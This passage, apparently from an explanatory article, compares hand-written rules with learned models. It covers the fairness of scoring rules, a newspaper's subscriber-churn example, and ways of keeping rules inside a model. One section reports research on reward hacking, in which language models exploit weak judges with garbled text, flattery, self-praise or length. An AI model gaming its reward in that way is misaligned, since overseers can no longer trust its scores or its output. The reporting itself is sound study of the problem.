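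The theorems don't show that the most accurate model is fairer. If the college ranked everyone by true merit, it would admit only 10 students from D, fewer than under the grades-only rule. The improved rule also used group membership, which the law may forbid. Both results assume that the college knows each pool's true average. They cover single-cue rules and decision trees, where each pool has fixed values on some cues and any values on the rest. They don't cover tallies, because a tally such as "two of the four signs" combines several such pools. One can check any rule by comparing people with the same output to see whether their outcomes differ by group or by a fact that the rule ignores.

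### When a model games its judge

Models can exploit scoring rules too. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit mistakes by the judge that sets its reward, which is called *reward hacking*.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a language model with rewards from hand-written programs. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming tasks it ran the model's code on test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process.

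No program could check whether a general answer was helpful, so the team used learned reward models for that. The final stage had 1,700 steps, and the team used the models' preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Hand-written checkers fail differently, by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers. For instance, a checker may not recognise that "180 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same. This share grew as the models producing the answers improved, so a checker that was good enough for one model could hold back a better one.

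Huang and colleagues then had a small language model recheck every answer the checker had rejected. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 using the checker alone, and training took about 26% longer. They also fine-tuned the language model to recognise correct answers. It then found 62% of those the checker had missed, up from 49%, but a model trained with it averaged only 55.6.

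Fine-tuned judges were generally easier to game during training. Empty characters or garbled text could fool judges that wrote out their reasoning, while judges that gave a direct verdict were more robust. The hand-written checker offers little protection in this arrangement, because every wrong answer it rejects goes on to the learned judge.

A written list of criteria, or *rubric*, doesn't prevent gaming either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a language model judging which criteria each answer met. They compared its decisions with those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

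Even with the strong judge, models that graded the answers without a rubric preferred the ones written before training. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such judges wrongly reward flattery, self-praise and length, while models trained with programs as graders tend to exploit the programs' explicit rules.

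Developers now commonly use both rule-based programs and language models as judges. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, advises making a task checkable by a program wherever possible, since a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rules and test cases as effective for easily checked tasks. For other tasks, DeepSeek now uses a language model that reasons about each answer using a rubric.

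For cases that have a program's check, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines it with a language model's rubric score in a single reward, giving the check 10% of the weight and the rubric score 90%. Both scores go up to 25. The check is meant to limit reward hacking, but its weight is so small that an answer that fails it can outscore one that passes. An answer that fails the check but gets full marks from the judge earns 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, while one that passes and gets 20 from the judge earns 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5.

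### Replacing a rule in steps

Zinkevich advises teams to launch with a simple rule and switch to machine learning once they have data and a clear aim. He roughly estimates that if a model would improve a product by 100%, a simple rule will deliver half that gain. He considers complex rules unmaintainable and learned models easier to update. Yan similarly treats 195 hand-written rules that nobody can change without breaking something as a sign that it is time to switch.

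XCON's maintainers would probably have agreed that complex rules are hard to maintain. But learned models also have maintenance problems, as Sculley and colleagues at Google warned, so the argument for replacing rules with a model applies to a list of 195 rules and much less to a score with four cues.

The safest way to start is to run the model silently. It receives live data and records a prediction for every subscriber, while staff keep acting on the rule. This shows whether the model gets the same inputs in daily use as it did in training, and its mistakes do no harm because nobody acts on its predictions. Zinkevich recommends planning for two or three copies of a system to run in parallel. He also suggests comparing a model with itself. Any differences mean the system is unstable, which will make other comparisons hard to interpret.

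The staff then look at the cases where the rule and the model disagree. If they disagree on 3% of cases, the model can't improve accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, and the newspaper may decide to stop there. If they disagree on more, reading a sample will often show why. To see which was right, the staff should again use only subscribers who got no call.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, used this method to choose a judge for complicated mathematical answers. They collected 168 cases in which a hand-written checker and the language model o3 disagreed, and compared both with human verdicts. o3 was right in 94% of the cases, so they used it for their evaluations. This is strong evidence for using o3 to judge finished answers, but weaker evidence for using it as a reward, because Huang and colleagues found that accuracy in such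 tests did not predict resistance to gaming.

The newspaper should decide how large a gain would justify the model's upkeep before the results come in, because someone who sets the figure afterwards will be tempted to choose one that the model meets. Suppose 20,000 people subscribe each year and maintaining the model costs 10,000 euros a year more than maintaining the rule. The model then has to save at least 500 euros per thousand subscribers. In the earlier test it saved between 200 and 800, so the newspaper would need to know which mistakes the model avoids.

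If the model passes, the newspaper can switch a few subscribers at a time and keep the rule as a fallback. The staff should decide in advance and write down when the rule takes over, for example when an important cue is missing or the number of people flagged doubles overnight. They could also leave a random 5% of subscribers under the rule permanently, so they can keep comparing it with the model and see whether it has become less accurate.

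### Keeping the rule as part of the model

A newspaper that adopts a model doesn't have to discard what its editors know. Zinkevich lists four ways to reuse a rule:

- Apply it before the model. If a sender is on a blocklist, the system blocks the message and the model never has to learn what the list means.
- Give the rule's output to the model as a cue.
- Give the model the rule's separate inputs, so that it can weight them differently.
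- Change the label. A shop that wants popular apps of good quality could multiply downloads by the average star rating and train the model to predict the result.

The first approach suits limits that must never be broken, but the model can't correct a limit that is wrong. In the second, the model learns from the data how much to rely on the rule. PDM-Hybrid, the driving planner, instead used its network only for the later part of each plan.

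Yan adds that rules can supply rough labels when there are no real ones. A model trained only on such labels learns to reproduce the rules, including their mistakes, so the newspaper would still need true outcomes to test it.

With few outcomes, the newspaper can simply average the rule's estimate and the data. Suppose the editor expects 30% of subscribers with 3 points to cancel, but only 3 of the first 20 who got no call have done so. If *r* is the rule's estimate, *m* is the number of cases it counts for, and *k* of *n* real subscribers have cancelled, the blended estimate is

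(*m* × *r* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*).

If the rule's 30% estimate counts as 40 cases and 3 of the 20 subscribers cancel, the combined estimate is (40 × 0.30 + 3)/(40 + 20) = 15/60, or 25%. That is above the 20% threshold, so the calls continue. Using only the 20 subscribers would have given 15%, and the calls would have stopped on very little evidence. If 30 of the first 200 cancel, the combined estimate falls to 42/240, or 17.5%, and the calls to this group should stop.

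The editor sets *m* according to how much they trust the rule. Counting the rule as 40 cases means expecting the true rate to typically be within about 7 percentage points of 30% (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 41) ≈ 0.07). An editor who would not be surprised by an error of 14 points should use about 10 cases, which gives an estimate of 20% after the first 20 subscribers. The formula gives old and new cases equal weight, so the staff should restart the count after a change such as a price rise.

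A model can also learn only to correct a set of rules. *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) uses this approach to predict the next event in a sequence. The first part of the system, RULES, learns a few dozen readable rules. For example, one rule might be that a customer who bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago will probably buy a motherboard or a power supply next. The researchers then freeze the rules and train a network to raise or lower the score of each possible event. They call the combination RUNES.

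At least one rule applied in 64% of test cases, averaged over four datasets. Out of every 100 such cases, the results were:

| | RUNES right | RUNES wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules right** | 40 | 3 |
| **Rules wrong** | 17 | 40 |

In these cases, the network changed 3 of the 43 correct predictions (7%) to wrong ones and corrected 17 of the 57 wrong ones (30%), raising accuracy from 43% to 57%.

Bauerschmidt and colleagues suggest trusting the rules when the network agrees with them. This is a reasonable way to get an explanation, but agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since both were wrong in 40% of the cases. On a fifth dataset, which the averages leave out, adding the network lowered accuracy from 19.6% to 18.3%.

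RUNES learns its rules, so the study doesn't show how well a network would correct an editor's rules, although the same design would work with them. An ordinary network without rules did as well as RUNES or slightly better on all five datasets, so the main benefit of combining rules with a network is that people can read part of the reasoning. On Amazon purchases, though, a rule applied to only 17% of predictions.

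The size of a correction may help engineers decide whether to accept it. On data from a rolling mill, the network's large changes to the rules' predictions were rarely wrong, but its small changes often were. An engineer who found the same pattern could use the network's prediction only when it differed greatly from the rules' prediction.
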